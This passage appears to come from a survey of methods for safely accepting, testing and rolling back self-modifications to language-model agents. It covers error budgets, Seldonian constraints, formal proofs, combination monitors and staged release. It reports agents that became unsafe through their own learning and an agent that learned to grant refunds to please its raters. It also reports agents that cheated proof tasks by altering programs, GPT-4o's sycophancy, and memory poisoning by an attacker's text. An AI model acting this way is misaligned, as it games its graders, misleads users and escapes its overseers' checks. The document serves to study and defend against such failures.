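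| 0.10 | 5% per test | 3.95% | 1.3 | 0.12 |
| | shared budget | 0.15% | 0.3 | 0.03 |

The shared budget ended with lower quality than the 5% rule in both cases, and in two further settings where progress made strong improvements more likely. When improvements were small, it lost about three quarters of the gain. It prevented very little damage, because almost all the false acceptances it avoided were changes with no effect, and the 5% rule adopted a harmful change in at most one of 2,000 runs. These results favour the simpler 5% rule where a mistake does little harm. That rule still has no guarantee for the whole run, which may matter more where a single bad change could do serious harm.

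Wu, Yin and colleagues also calculated how the chance of accepting an improvement of 0.10 falls during a run. With at most 512 observations per test, the chance was 29% at the 5% level but under 5% at the stricter level used for the tenth test. This was partly due to the bet size, for which an improvement of 0.10 was almost exactly the break-even point. But even the best possible test would have had only a 15% chance of accepting the improvement at the tenth test's level.

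The method has had only a brief trial on a real learning system. Wu, Yin and colleagues trained an image classifier on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories. They then trained three versions of it further, each at a different learning rate, picked the one that did best on development images, and compared it with the incumbent on 25,000 random draws from a separate pool of confirmation images. The candidate won 3,941 comparisons and lost 954, a gain of 11.9 percentage points, so it became the new incumbent. The best version from a second round of training, which started from this new incumbent, was 0.4 points ahead on the development images but won 401 comparisons and lost 405 on the confirmation images, so the system rejected it. On a final set of unused images, the two versions differed by only 0.04 points.

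Both decisions seem right, but a 5% limit per test would have led to the same ones, so the run shows only that the procedure works in practice. The paper's September 2026 revision also no longer counts several earlier results as certified improvements. On one image benchmark, for example, the measured gain over 30 paired training runs was 2.2 points, but every lower confidence bound was below zero. Sengupta built a similar test into a coding agent but left it out of the live runs because it took too long.

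### How many tasks a test needs

For a simple test with a fixed number of tasks, Wu, Yin and colleagues give a number that is always sufficient. If the candidate's true gain is $\mu$ and we want power $1-\beta$, it is enough to have

$$n > \frac{2}{\mu^2}\left(\sqrt{\ln\frac{1}{\delta_k}} + \sqrt{\ln\frac{1}{\beta}}\right)^2.$$

With $\delta = 0.05$ for the whole run, the first test has $\delta_1 = 0.025$. For 80% power, $\beta = 0.2$. The two square roots are 1.92 and 1.27, their sum squared is about 10.2, and doubling gives 20.3. For a gain of ten percentage points we divide by $0.1^2$ and get about 2,000 paired tasks. For a gain of two points we divide by $0.02^2$ and get about 51,000. Later tests need more tasks because their error shares are smaller:

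| Test | Error share | Tasks for a ten-point gain | Tasks for a two-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2.5% | 2,000 | 51,000 |
| 10th | 0.045% | 3,300 | 82,000 |
| 100th | 0.0005% | 4,500 | 113,000 |

The number of tasks depends much more on the size of the gain than on the number of tests. More tests raise it only slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the error share.

These figures are pessimistic because the formula allows for the largest possible variation between tasks. If the two versions give different results on only a fifth of tasks, a test that counts wins and losses needs, by a standard approximation, about 160 tasks in the first round to detect a ten-point gain and about 3,900 to detect a two-point gain. Those numbers are far more manageable, but still larger than many agent benchmarks. *Stateful CARS* (2026) used 15 tasks, which were too few even to show that a new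 method reduced an agent's performance by no more than 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, and estimates that showing this would take 10 to 100 times as many.

With a small test set, the system soon has to stop accepting changes. In the earlier example, 40 tasks contained about six decisive ones. A worthless candidate wins all six with probability 1/64, or 1.6%. This is below the first test's error share of 2.5% but above the second's share of 0.83%, so from the second test onwards even a perfect result would not justify accepting a change.

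Wu, Yin and colleagues prove a more general version. If no test uses more than $N$ win-or-loss observations, any set of results is at most $2^N$ times as likely for an excellent candidate as for a worthless one. The chance of acceptance at test $k$ is therefore at most $2^N\delta_k$. These chances have a finite sum, so the agent will accept only finitely many changes, however good its candidates are. For $N = 512$ this limit is too large to matter in practice, and tests that use more observations over time can avoid it.

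Statisticians call the gradual exhaustion of an error budget *alpha-death*. BAC avoids it by returning the error shares of old tests to the budget, but gives up the lifetime guarantee. If the number of tests is known in advance, equal shares leave more of the budget for later tests. With 20 planned tests and $\delta = 0.05$, each test gets a share of 0.25%. An agent can also save its budget by screening candidates on development tasks first, since only a confirmation test uses an error share.

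Using fresh tasks for every test also requires a large supply of tasks. Hamm and Zhang show that one hidden set can serve for many decisions if the search receives only a pass or fail result for each candidate. Rejections then add very little to the required size of the set, which depends mainly on the number of acceptances. Suppose an agent has six categories of task and makes 100 decisions, and we want a 5% chance that any measured success rate is off by more than five points. By their formulas, fresh data require about 2,200 tasks per category for each decision, or roughly 220,000 per category in all. A reused set that allows up to five acceptances needs about 6,800 per category. After the fifth acceptance, the agent needs a new set.

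### Gains that must outweigh the losses

The error budget makes a decline unlikely but doesn't measure how much the agent has improved. Cai and colleagues derive a minimum improvement for each adopted change by looking separately at the tasks the incumbent fails and those it solves.

Let $Z$ be the incumbent's failure rate. Let $L$ be the candidate's gain on failed tasks, counted as a share of all tasks. Let $D$ be the average size of the change on solved tasks, in either direction, and let $\kappa$ be the largest such change the rule allows. If $D \le \kappa$, then

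$$J(q) - J(p) \;\ge\; L - (1-Z)\,\kappa,$$

because in the worst case every change on solved tasks is a loss. A task that the incumbent solves only half the time counts half as failed and half as solved.

For the version that repaired 10 tasks out of 100 and broke 6 of the 70 that the baseline solved, $Z = 0.3$, $L = 0.10$ and $D = 6/70 \approx 0.086$. If the rule allows $\kappa = 0.10$, the guaranteed gain is $0.10 - 0.7 \times 0.10 = 0.03$. The true gain is 0.04.

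In practice these quantities have to be estimated. The *Two-Gate* rule approves a candidate if its measured gain on failed tasks is at least a threshold $\tau$, its measured change on solved tasks is at most $\kappa$, and the following safety margin is positive:

$$\Delta = \tau - \varepsilon_L - (1 - \hat{Z} + \varepsilon_Z)(\kappa + \varepsilon_D).$$

Here $\hat{Z}$ is the measured failure rate, and each $\varepsilon$ is a bound on the error of one of the three measurements. With $\tau = \kappa = 0.10$ and error bounds of 0.01, the margin is $0.09 - 0.71 \times 0.11$, or about 0.012, so the candidate passes. If the error bounds are 0.02 instead, the margin is slightly negative and the same candidate fails.

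Each margin is a lower limit on the true gain, so the margins of all adopted changes add up. Cai and colleagues prove that

$$J(\text{latest version}) - J(\text{baseline}) \;\ge\; \text{the sum of } \Delta \text{ over all adopted changes},$$

with an error probability no larger than the sum of the error probabilities at each step. Ten adoptions with a margin of 0.012 therefore guarantee an improvement of at least 12 percentage points. For an agent that starts at 70%, there is room for at most 25 such adoptions before it reaches 100%. After each adoption, the agent needs new data on which tasks it solves, because the old records describe its predecessor and also influenced the decision.

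The rule has a *performance ceiling*, a level above which it cannot approve any candidate. If the agent fails a share $Z$ of its tasks, repairing them can gain at most $Z$, but the rule requires a gain above $(1-Z)\kappa$. With $\kappa = 0.10$, no candidate can meet this requirement once the agent solves about 91% of its tasks, even if all measurements are exact. Measurement error lowers the ceiling further. The ceiling exists because the rule always deducts the full permitted change, even from a candidate that breaks nothing.

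Cai and colleagues therefore propose a second rule, which deducts the candidate's own measured losses plus an allowance for error. It can approve improvements above the old ceiling, but confirming them takes more evaluations as the agent nears a perfect score. If the agent is a distance $u$ from that score, the worst-case number grows at least in proportion to $1/u$, whatever test is used.

The guarantee also weakens if the mix of tasks changes. At each step, the theorem lowers the guaranteed success rate by the share of tasks that would have to be replaced to turn the old mix into the new one. If 2% of the mix changes at each of 20 steps, the total deduction is 40 percentage points. Five adoptions with a margin of 0.012 add only six points, so the latest version could be as much as 34 points below the baseline's original success rate. This is the worst case, in which every replaced task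 turns from a certain success into a certain failure.

In an experiment on data-science programming problems, validation was strict enough to stop nearly all progress. A language model produced 288 modified harnesses using three methods. In later repeated runs on other tasks, 26% to 39% of them, depending on the method, appeared to meet the targets for gain and for change on solved tasks. The validation rule used 48 tasks for each comparison and approved two harnesses. One rejected candidate had a measured gain of 14.6 points on failed tasks, but its lower confidence bound was 3.8, below the target of 5. The later runs supported an overall improvement of at least 5.6 points for this candidate, and it could probably have passed with more validation tasks.

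### Incumbent, baseline or both

If every adopted change truly raises average quality, comparing each one with the incumbent is enough to protect the average, but individual categories of task can still decline if the rule allows each a small loss. Suppose the refund agent handles equal numbers of damaged items and lost parcels, and every category may fall up to five points below the incumbent. Each change lowers the success rate on damaged items by five points and raises it on lost parcels by six, so it passes both the average check and the category check. After ten changes, the success rate has fallen from 80% to 30% on damaged items and risen from 30% to 90% on lost parcels, while the average has risen from 55% to 60%.

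Hamm and Zhang prevent a gradual decline by combining two comparisons. The candidate's average must beat the incumbent's by a set margin, and no category may fall more than a tolerance $\eta$ below a reference level that never moves down, which is either the baseline's score or the best score the category has reached so far. If every measured success rate is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, no category can be more than $\eta + 2\varepsilon$ below its true starting level. The measurement error counts twice because the baseline's score and the current version's score may each be off by $\varepsilon$. With $\eta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.03$, the limit is 11 percentage points, however many changes the agent adopts.

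The experiment compared five rules on a small language model that rewrote its own prompt for six kinds of arithmetic and geometry problem. Each rule had 15 runs of 50 decisions. A run counted as losing a category if its success rate on that kind of problem ever fell more than 20 points below its starting value.

| Requirement for the average | Categories compared with | Gain in average accuracy (points) | Runs that lost a category |
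|---|---|---|---|
| any higher score | no check | 44 | 7 of 15 |
| a clear lead | no check | 40 | 6 of 15 |
| a clear lead | incumbent | 34 | 0 of 15 |
| a clear lead | baseline | 37 | 0 of 15 |
| a clear lead | best level so far | 34 | 0 of 15 |

In one run without a category check, the first accepted edit raised average accuracy from 39% to 61%, but accuracy on geometry fell from 29% to 8%. Later edits repaired the losses in every category that had declined, so testing only the final prompt would have missed them. If the agent had been in daily use, customers with requests in those categories would have had worse service until the repairs.

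The incumbent check did as well as the others here, but these runs had only about four acceptances each, too few for small losses to build up. In simulations with 300 decisions and strong conflict between categories, it lost a category in 20% to 58% of runs, depending on the problem, compared with fewer than 1% for the checks against the baseline and the best level. But the baseline check often allowed earlier improvements to be lost. In up to 66% of runs, some category fell more than 20 points below its best level, compared with at most 2% with the best-level check.

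These simulations used small samples, for which the theorem guarantees very little. When Hamm and Zhang enforced its conditions, none of about 600,000 accepted edits lowered the true average. But with 100 tasks per category, the rules accepted only one edit in 18,000 runs. With 20,000 tasks per category and moderate conflict, the baseline check achieved 86% of the gain possible with exact measurement.

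Protecting solved tasks can also raise the final score, as in Wang and colleagues' tests of skill documents. *EvoMoSkill* (2026) trains a collection of skills for language-model agents. Removing its limit on newly broken tasks lowered test scores in all nine combinations of benchmark and model, by 6.4 points on average.

For most agents, it therefore seems sensible to compare a new version's average score with the incumbent's, and its scores in important categories with the baseline's. If people have come to rely on improvements in a category, the best score so far is a better standard for it, but this leaves the least room for further change. If the tasks or outside services change, a stored baseline score is no longer enough. The baseline must be run again, so each task needs three runs instead of two.

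## Constraints on behaviour that an average score does not measure

The tests so far compare versions by how many tasks they solve, in total or in each category. A new version can pass them all and still do more harm than the baseline. If an edit makes the refund agent pay out without checking who is asking, conversations become shorter, fewer customers give up, and the success rate rises. Some payments now go to strangers, but those conversations still count as solved. Other harms don't affect the score because the test tasks never give the agent a chance to cause them. For example, if an agent stops refusing requests for malicious software, its score on ordinary programming problems stays the same.

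### How agents became less safe while learning

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, use the term *misevolution* for harmful side effects of an agent's own learning. They studied changes to an agent's model, memory, tools and workflow (the sequence of steps and model calls that produces an answer).

In tests of models that train themselves on tasks they have made up, every model gave fewer safe responses after the training than before, even when the training data contained nothing openly harmful. The decline was gradual in the two models that were tested every ten steps. An agent that learned to operate a computer by practising on its own failures had avoided phishing websites before the training but clicked on them afterwards.

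To test memory, they let a coding agent work on software problems for three rounds and store the strategies it learned. To test workflow, they used a search procedure that rearranged an agent's model calls over 20 rounds to raise its score on short programming problems, and kept the highest-scoring version. They then asked both agents to write malicious software. The last column of the table shows the effect of a simple remedy, an added instruction to treat memories as mere references or to pay attention to safety.

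| What changed | Harmful requests | Before | After | With added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| | carried out | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| | carried out | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The new workflow generated three answers and selected one, which helps with ordinary programming. But when a request was harmful, it tended to select the most detailed answer, which was also the most dangerous.

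An agent with memory can also learn to please its grader. In a simulation of 100 customer-service conversations, an agent's behaviour was stable until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to associate refunds with good ratings, and its rate of unsafe answers rose sharply. An acceptance test based on customer ratings would have favoured this change.

To test tools that agents write for themselves, Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of tasks. The first task was harmless and led the agent to write a tool, such as one that unpacks archive files. The second let the agent reuse the tool where a weakness would matter, such as on an archive built to overwrite system files. The agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average across eight models. This figure is the overall rate for agents with self-written tools, not an increase over a baseline, so it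 is weaker evidence of decline than the figures in the table. The agents were also poor at vetting other people's tools. When offered popular software projects with hidden malicious code, the best of six models refused 7.3% of them. An explicit instruction to check for safety raised this to 69%. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

### Stating a harm as a constraint

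An obvious precaution is to measure harms separately and reject any candidate that makes them worse. *SafeEvolve* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies this to edits to an agent's safety instructions and skills. A candidate must raise the average reward by a set margin without doing worse on safety, ordinary tasks or the quality of its tool calls. But this rule compares measured values, so a more harmful version can pass by luck.

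*Seldonian algorithms* limit the chance of that. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, named them after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user describes each harm by a function $g_i$, which is positive if a version does more of that harm than the user accepts. If the algorithm $a$ produces the version $a(D)$ from data $D$, it must satisfy

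$$\Pr\big(g_i(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1-\delta_i \quad \text{for every constraint } i.$$

A simple algorithm of this kind works like high-confidence policy improvement, which Thomas and colleagues treat as a special case where the only harm is a drop in the main objective. It uses one part of the data to find a version that performs well and seems likely to pass the safety test. The test then uses the other part to compute an upper confidence bound on each $g_i$. If any bound is above zero, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" and the baseline stays in place.

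To compare a candidate $\pi$ with the baseline $\pi_b$, they write the constraint as

$$g(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[r' \mid \pi_b] - \mathbb{E}[r' \mid \pi],$$

where $r'$ is a second reward that measures only the harm. Let $r'$ be −1 for a conversation in which the refund agent pays the wrong person and 0 for any other. If the baseline does this in 0.5% of conversations and the candidate in 0.8%, then $g = -0.005 + 0.008 = 0.003$. The candidate breaks the constraint, however many more tasks it solves.

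With this form, the algorithm usually rejects a candidate that causes exactly as much harm as the baseline, such as one that only changes the wording of emails. The constraint holds for that candidate because $g = 0$, but with $\delta = 0.05$ the upper bound is above zero about 95% of the time. To accept neutral changes, the user has to subtract a tolerance from $g$.

We can estimate how large the tolerance must be with the formula from UMass' *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm*, a University of Massachusetts tutorial. If the measured values of $g$ on $m$ test tasks have mean $\hat{\mu}$ and standard deviation $s$, the upper bound is

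$$\hat{\mu} + \frac{s}{\sqrt{m}}\,t_{1-\delta,\,m-1},$$

where $t$ is a percentile of Student's distribution, about 1.64 for large $m$ and $\delta = 0.05$. Suppose both versions cause harm on 1% of 2,000 test tasks, but on different tasks. Then $\hat{\mu} = 0$, $s$ is about 0.14, and the bound is about 0.5 percentage points. The test can therefore rule out only an increase of more than half the baseline's rate. Reducing the tolerance to 0.1 points would take about 54,000 tasks.

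Thomas and colleagues tried the method on a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The policy set the insulin dose before each meal, and the constraint was that low blood sugar must not become more common. An ordinary learning algorithm often returned policies that violated this constraint, even though its reward penalised low blood sugar. A penalty lets the algorithm trade harm against success without limiting the harm. The Seldonian algorithm never returned a policy that violated the constraint in 200 trials, and it found safe improvements with one to five months of data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the same data split and safety test to training language models.

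### More constraints and rarer harms

Each constraint has its own error probability $\delta_i$. If every $\delta_i$ is 5%, the chance of returning a harmful version is at most 5%, however many constraints there are, so we don't need to divide the 5% among them. The same is true of BAC's comparisons against several earlier versions. We need to divide it only to state upper limits for all the harms at once. For five limits to hold together with 95% confidence, each needs an error probability of 1%.

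The main drawback of extra constraints is that good versions fail more often. Suppose a good version has a 90% chance of passing each test and the results are independent. Its chance of passing every test is 59% with five tests and 12% with twenty. Each constraint also needs suitable data. Ordinary refund requests reveal little about how the agent responds to fraud, so somebody has to collect fraud test cases separately.

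Rare harms need the most data, and the formula above fails for them. If no test task shows any harm, $\hat{\mu}$ and $s$ are both zero, so the upper bound is zero even after only ten tasks. A better limit uses the chance of seeing no harm in $n$ tasks, which is $(1-p)^n$ if harm occurs in each task with probability $p$. This chance falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$, so the 95% upper limit on the harm rate is about $3/n$.

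The limit rises if the test has to meet a stricter error level. With the error budget of Wu, Yin and colleagues, the tenth test in a series has an error share of 0.045%, and the limit becomes $7.7/n$:

| Highest acceptable rate of harm | Harm-free tasks needed (5% error) | Harm-free tasks needed (tenth test) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 770 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 7,700 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 770,000 |

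A single harmful outcome raises the 5% limit from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$. Even if 3,000 test tasks produce no harm, the limit is 1 in 1,000, so a shop that handles 10,000 requests a day could still make ten wrong payments daily. Testers can find rare harms sooner by choosing difficult cases, such as forged receipts, but the limit then applies to those cases and not to everyday work.

Some baselines never cause a particular harm. If the refund agent's control code passes every claim above $200 to a person, the agent itself never pays a false claim above $200. Showing that a candidate's rate of that harm is also exactly zero requires a proof, because no number of harm-free tests can establish it.

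### Proving a constraint instead of testing it

Banerjee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEVerA*, describe a system that adopts only agents with such a proof. A planning model writes candidate agents as programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The user supplies a condition $\Phi$ that says which inputs $x$ are valid and a rule $\Psi$ that the output $f(x)$ must obey. The checker accepts a program $f$ only if it can prove that

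$$\Phi(x) \Rightarrow \Psi(x, f(x)) \quad \text{for every input } x.$$

If the proof fails, the planning model receives the error and tries again. The system tunes its language models to solve more tasks only after a program has passed.

Nobody can prove what a language model will write, so the proof has to hold for any output. Each call to a model therefore has a guard that checks the output against a stated condition. If the check fails, the guard sends the model a description of the error and requests a new output, up to five attempts in the experiments. If every attempt fails, a simple fallback program supplies an output that provably meets the condition. For the refund agent, the condition might be that a payment never exceeds the order's price and always follows an identity check, and the fallback could pass the case to a person. Because the guard works for all parameter values of the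 model, later tuning cannot break the rule.

The experiments included two sets of tasks in which the agent had to add notes to a program so that the checker could prove it correct. Agents sometimes cheated by changing the program itself, and the rule forbade this. In two sets of customer-service tasks, every tool call had to follow company policy. The table compares the system with a version of itself that ignored the rules:

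| Tasks | Violations without rules | Success without rules | Violations with rules | Success with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program proofs (HumanEvalDafny) | 5.1% | 84.8% | 0% | 97.0% |
| Program proofs (DafnyBench) | 7.9% | 79.2% | 0% | 89.1% |
| Retail service | 10.3% | 49.4% | 0% | 53.6% |
| Airline service | 25.5% | 44.7% | 0% | 52.6% |

Banerjee and colleagues argue that the rules improve success by excluding shortcuts, so the search has to find better strategies. The evidence for this is stronger for program proofs than for customer service, where the test sets were small. The airline gain was three tasks out of 38. The fallback produced the final output in 21.6% of the airline tasks, and by itself it solved only about 5% of them.

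On mathematical word problems, where answers had to follow a fixed grammar, tuning raised accuracy from 53.2% to 66.0% with no violations. In another test, the system had to find formulas that fitted noisy data and stayed within known bounds. It found a provably correct program for 33 of 35 problems and no solution for the other two.

These examples indicate that people can formally specify the order and content of tool calls, the format of an output, limits on a number, or that a file must stay unchanged. A guarantee that the system meets such a specification covers every valid input, so it still holds when the mix of tasks changes. But nobody has a formal definition of a helpful reply or a fair decision, and the system improves overall task success as well as it can, without a guarantee. Even a precise rule covers only what the program can observe. A proof can ensure that an identity check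 comes before each payment, but not that the customer is telling the truth about a broken vase. The proof also assumes that the user's checking functions are correct and that the Dafny code is translated correctly into the language that runs.

Proofs and Seldonian tests protect only against harms that somebody has written down. Thomas and colleagues state that their method doesn't address behaviour the user never considered.

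### Changes that are harmful only in combination

Checking each change separately can miss a harm that two changes cause together. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a simple example in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*. Members of an authorised group may use any bank account the agent knows about. One update adds Bob to the group, and another stores the details of a bank account in memory. Either update is harmless alone, but together they give Bob access to the account.

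To test whether this happens in practice, they used existing methods to generate updates to an agent's memory, prompts, skills and tools, without trying to make the updates harmful. For each pair of updates, they ran the agent with neither, with each one alone and with both. They kept only pairs in which the original agent was safe and each update alone was safe and useful.

| Benchmark | Eligible pairs | Unsafe together | Still unsafe with the monitor |
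|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 157 | 22 (14.0%) | 2 |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 11 | 2 (18.2%) | 0 |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,243 | 19 (1.5%) | 1 |

They also found 18 sets of three updates in which every pair was safe but all three together were unsafe. Zhang and colleagues point out that the percentages are not estimates for deployed agents. The AgentDojo cases, for instance, all come from variants of one banking task and a pool of only 11 updates, so the 22 failures are far from independent.

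An agent that tests each candidate change on top of all earlier ones has some protection, because it tests the changes together. But it detects a harmful combination only if one of the test tasks uses both changes. A method that re-evaluated the whole harness after each update still left 6 of the 22 AgentDojo failures. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. With three kinds of component and $n$ stored items of each, there are $3n^2 + n^3$ combinations, which is 1,300 for $n = 10$ and over a million for $n = 100$.

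Zhang and colleagues therefore check combinations while the agent is working. Their monitor keeps a map of items that might interact, and after each update a small language model judges which new interactions are plausible. When all the items in one of these interactions contribute to the same decision, a safety checker examines the resulting action and can block it before it takes effect. The monitor checked 20% to 34% of actions and added 20 to 33 seconds per task, compared with 80 to 140 seconds for checking every action.

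The results in the last column of the table are probably optimistic, because the safety checker used the same criteria that the benchmarks use to score safety, and a deployed agent has no such ready-made standard. The zero for Agent-SafetyBench is also weak evidence, since zero failures in 11 cases is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 24%. Blocking an action leaves both updates in place, so the monitor has to catch the same combination every time it comes up.

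## Undoing a change after it has been deployed

To remove a harmful update instead of blocking its effects each time, somebody has to restore an earlier version, which engineers call *rollback*. It has five parts:

1. A saved version that worked.
2. A signal that reflects how well the new version is doing, such as the share of tasks it solves.
3. A trigger, which sets how far the signal may fall before the old version returns.
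4. The restoration itself.
5. A check that the restored system works as it did before.

The final check matters because even a perfectly restored version can fail if outside services have changed since it last ran.

The trigger for withdrawing a new version has to balance false alarms against missed declines. Suppose a new version handles 500 tasks a day and is exactly as good as the old one, which solves 70%. Its daily success rate still varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about two percentage points. If the shop withdraws the new version after any day below 68%, it has an 83% chance of withdrawing this equally good version within ten days. A trigger at 65% reduces that chance to 7%, but a true decline of two points would go unnoticed for ten days almost half the time. An anytime-valid test like PACE's, with the roles of the two versions reversed, does better because it accumulates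 evidence over several days. Wrongly withdrawing a version is also less serious than wrongly accepting one, since it only brings back a version that worked.

### Worse by a limited amount for a limited time

An acceptance test tries to keep bad changes out. Rollback lets some of them in and limits how long they stay, so the promise is no longer "never worse" but "worse by a limited amount for a limited time". Suppose a new version's success rate is lower by $d$, it handles a share $s$ of the $v$ tasks that arrive each day, and $T$ days pass before the old version is back. The expected number of extra failures is

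$$d \times s \times v \times T.$$

If the refund agent receives 10,000 tasks a day, a bad edit that lowers its success rate by ten percentage points and takes two days to detect causes about 2,000 extra failures. This assumes the edit is undone as soon as it is detected.

A *staged release* reduces $s$. The new version first handles a small share of the traffic while the old version handles the rest, and its share grows in steps if nothing goes wrong. At a 5% share, the same bad edit causes about 100 extra failures. Even a version that failed every task would cause only 700, well within an exploration budget that permits a 10% shortfall.

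Staged release also lets the shop compare the two versions fairly. If a postal strike makes refunds harder to settle, both versions' success rates fall, and the shop can see that a rollback wouldn't help. After a full release, the shop can compare the new version only with last week's figures.

However, evidence builds up more slowly with a small share. Suppose the shop learns the outcome of each task two days later, when the customer replies. The table shows how many tasks an ordinary 5% test needs for an 80% chance of detecting a decline from 70%, and how many extra failures occur by then.

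| Fall in success rate | Tasks needed | Days to detection at a 5% share | Extra failures at a 5% share | Extra failures at full traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 140 | 2.3 | 114 | 2,014 |
| 2 points | 3,300 | 8.6 | 86 | 466 |
| 1 point | 13,000 | 28 | 140 | 330 |

The test needs the same number of tasks whatever share the changed agent receives, so a staged release reduces only the failures that occur while the shop waits for outcomes. With a ten-point fall, nearly all the failures occur during that wait. With a one-point fall, the reduction is smaller and detection takes four weeks, which is too slow for an agent that edits itself every night.

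Rare harms can also go undetected. Two days at a 5% share cover only 1,000 tasks, a third of the number needed to rule out a rate of one wrong payment per 1,000 tasks. The limit on losses applies to each change separately. If an agent releases one bad edit a week and each causes 100 extra failures, that adds up to 5,200 extra failures a year, even if every rollback works as planned.

### When users like the worse version

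These calculations assume that the signal falls when the system gets worse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case where it didn't. In April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The model had not changed itself, but its training included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model was noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning it tried too hard to please users. It flattered them, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

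The update generally did well on OpenAI's evaluation datasets, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no pre-release test measured sycophancy. OpenAI decided to trust the users' positive reactions and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was in effect the first step of a staged release. It failed as a safeguard because people often approve of answers that agree with them. A larger test would have measured their approval more precisely but probably wouldn't have revealed the problem.

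The release began on Thursday, April 24 and reached all users on Friday. By Sunday, the problem was clear from user feedback and internal signals. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. Changing the prompt can be a useful stopgap, but it is also a new change written in a hurry.

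OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the matter, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. At that scale, even a 5% share could reach 25 million people in a week. Restoring the old model also did not undo the effects of advice that people had already followed.

OpenAI's early view was that several changes had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem together, much like the combinations of harmless updates in Zhang and colleagues' study. The company said it would add tests for sycophancy and block future releases that showed it, even when A/B tests looked good.

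### What an agent has to save

OpenAI had a complete earlier model to go back to. A language-model agent has more parts, and some of them keep changing while it works.

| Part | What to save | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and control code | the full text and all settings | nobody can reconstruct the old behaviour |
| Model | the exact version, which must also remain available | the old prompt runs on a model that nobody tested it with |
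| Tools | their code, descriptions and permissions | the old version calls a tool that no longer exists |
| Memory and skills | the contents, with the origin of every entry | the old version follows rules that the bad one wrote |
| Queued work | planned payments, messages and retries | the bad version's decisions take effect after its removal |

Memory is the hardest part to undo. Suppose a bad edit to the prompt leads the refund agent to store the note "customers abroad don't need proof of loss". A week later, the agent turns this note and several others into a skill for handling foreign parcels. The shop then restores the old prompt, but the agent still reads the skill and keeps making the same mistake. If the shop restores the old memory too, the agent loses everything useful it has learned since.

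*EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) cites an attack in which an attacker's text entered an agent's long-term memory, stayed there across sessions and later caused unauthorised actions.

To remove only the bad entries, the shop needs a record of which version wrote each entry and which earlier entries it drew on. Even then, deleting everything that depends on a bad entry may remove too much. If 5% of entries come from the bad version and the agent reads 20 entries before writing a new one, 64% of new entries will draw on at least one bad entry. A simpler precaution is to let a new version write to its own copy of the memory during the staged release. If the release goes badly, the shop discards that copy.

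### MOSS: approval, a health check and automatic rollback

Some agents rewrite both their prompts and the program code around their model. *MOSS* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people use through chat services such as Slack. MOSS collects conversations that went badly, which it finds through regular scans or user complaints. A separate coding agent looks for the cause, plans a fix and writes the code, with a review of both the plan and the code. The new version then tries the same tasks several times in containers, which are isolated environments without access to the user's data.

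If the trial succeeds and the user approves, MOSS restarts the assistant with the new code and checks it every five seconds for up to 90 seconds. Each check looks for four signs that the program is running, including a status signal no more than 30 seconds old. If three checks in a row succeed, MOSS confirms the new version. Otherwise, it automatically restores the last version that worked.

These checks show that the agent runs, but not that it does its job well. A refund agent that replied promptly but paid the wrong people would pass in well under a minute. The regular scan might find its bad conversations later, but MOSS would use them as evidence for another rewrite rather than roll back the change. The main protections against a version that runs but performs worse are therefore the trial and the user's approval. Users can read the plan, the code and the trial scores before they decide,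 but many would struggle to judge the one change that the paper reports, which added 177 lines of code.

MOSS doesn't use staged release because each assistant is a single program tied to one user's data. Running two versions side by side would mean routing each conversation to the right one or moving data between them. When MOSS replaces the program, it leaves the user's conversations, memory, login details and settings untouched, so the new version can continue where the old one stopped. But restoring the old program doesn't repair any damage a bad version has done to the memory.

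The experiment used four tasks, such as checking whether support tickets met agreed deadlines. After one rewrite, the average score rose from 0.25 to 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same four tasks served as evidence for the rewrite and as the final test, so the effect on other tasks is unknown. Approval was automatic in this run and the new version passed its health check, so the run did not test whether either safeguard would stop a bad change.

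### Accepting only changes that can be undone

Restoring a whole saved version also discards any useful changes the agent has made since then. Sah and colleagues' system, EvoUndo, is designed to remove a single change. It accepts a change only if the agent has also written a program that undoes it and that program passes a test.

Suppose a change raises a time limit from 30 to 60 seconds. The new value doesn't reveal the old one, so the agent must record the 30 beforehand. It must also record whether the setting existed at all, because if it didn't, undoing the change means deleting the setting. Let $s$ be the state of the harness, $m(s)$ its state after the change, and $w(s)$ the information recorded beforehand. The undo program $u$ must satisfy

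$$u\big(m(s),\, w(s),\, r\big) \simeq s,$$

where $r$ is a list of any connections that the change opened. The sign $\simeq$ means that the two states are the same apart from details such as file timestamps.

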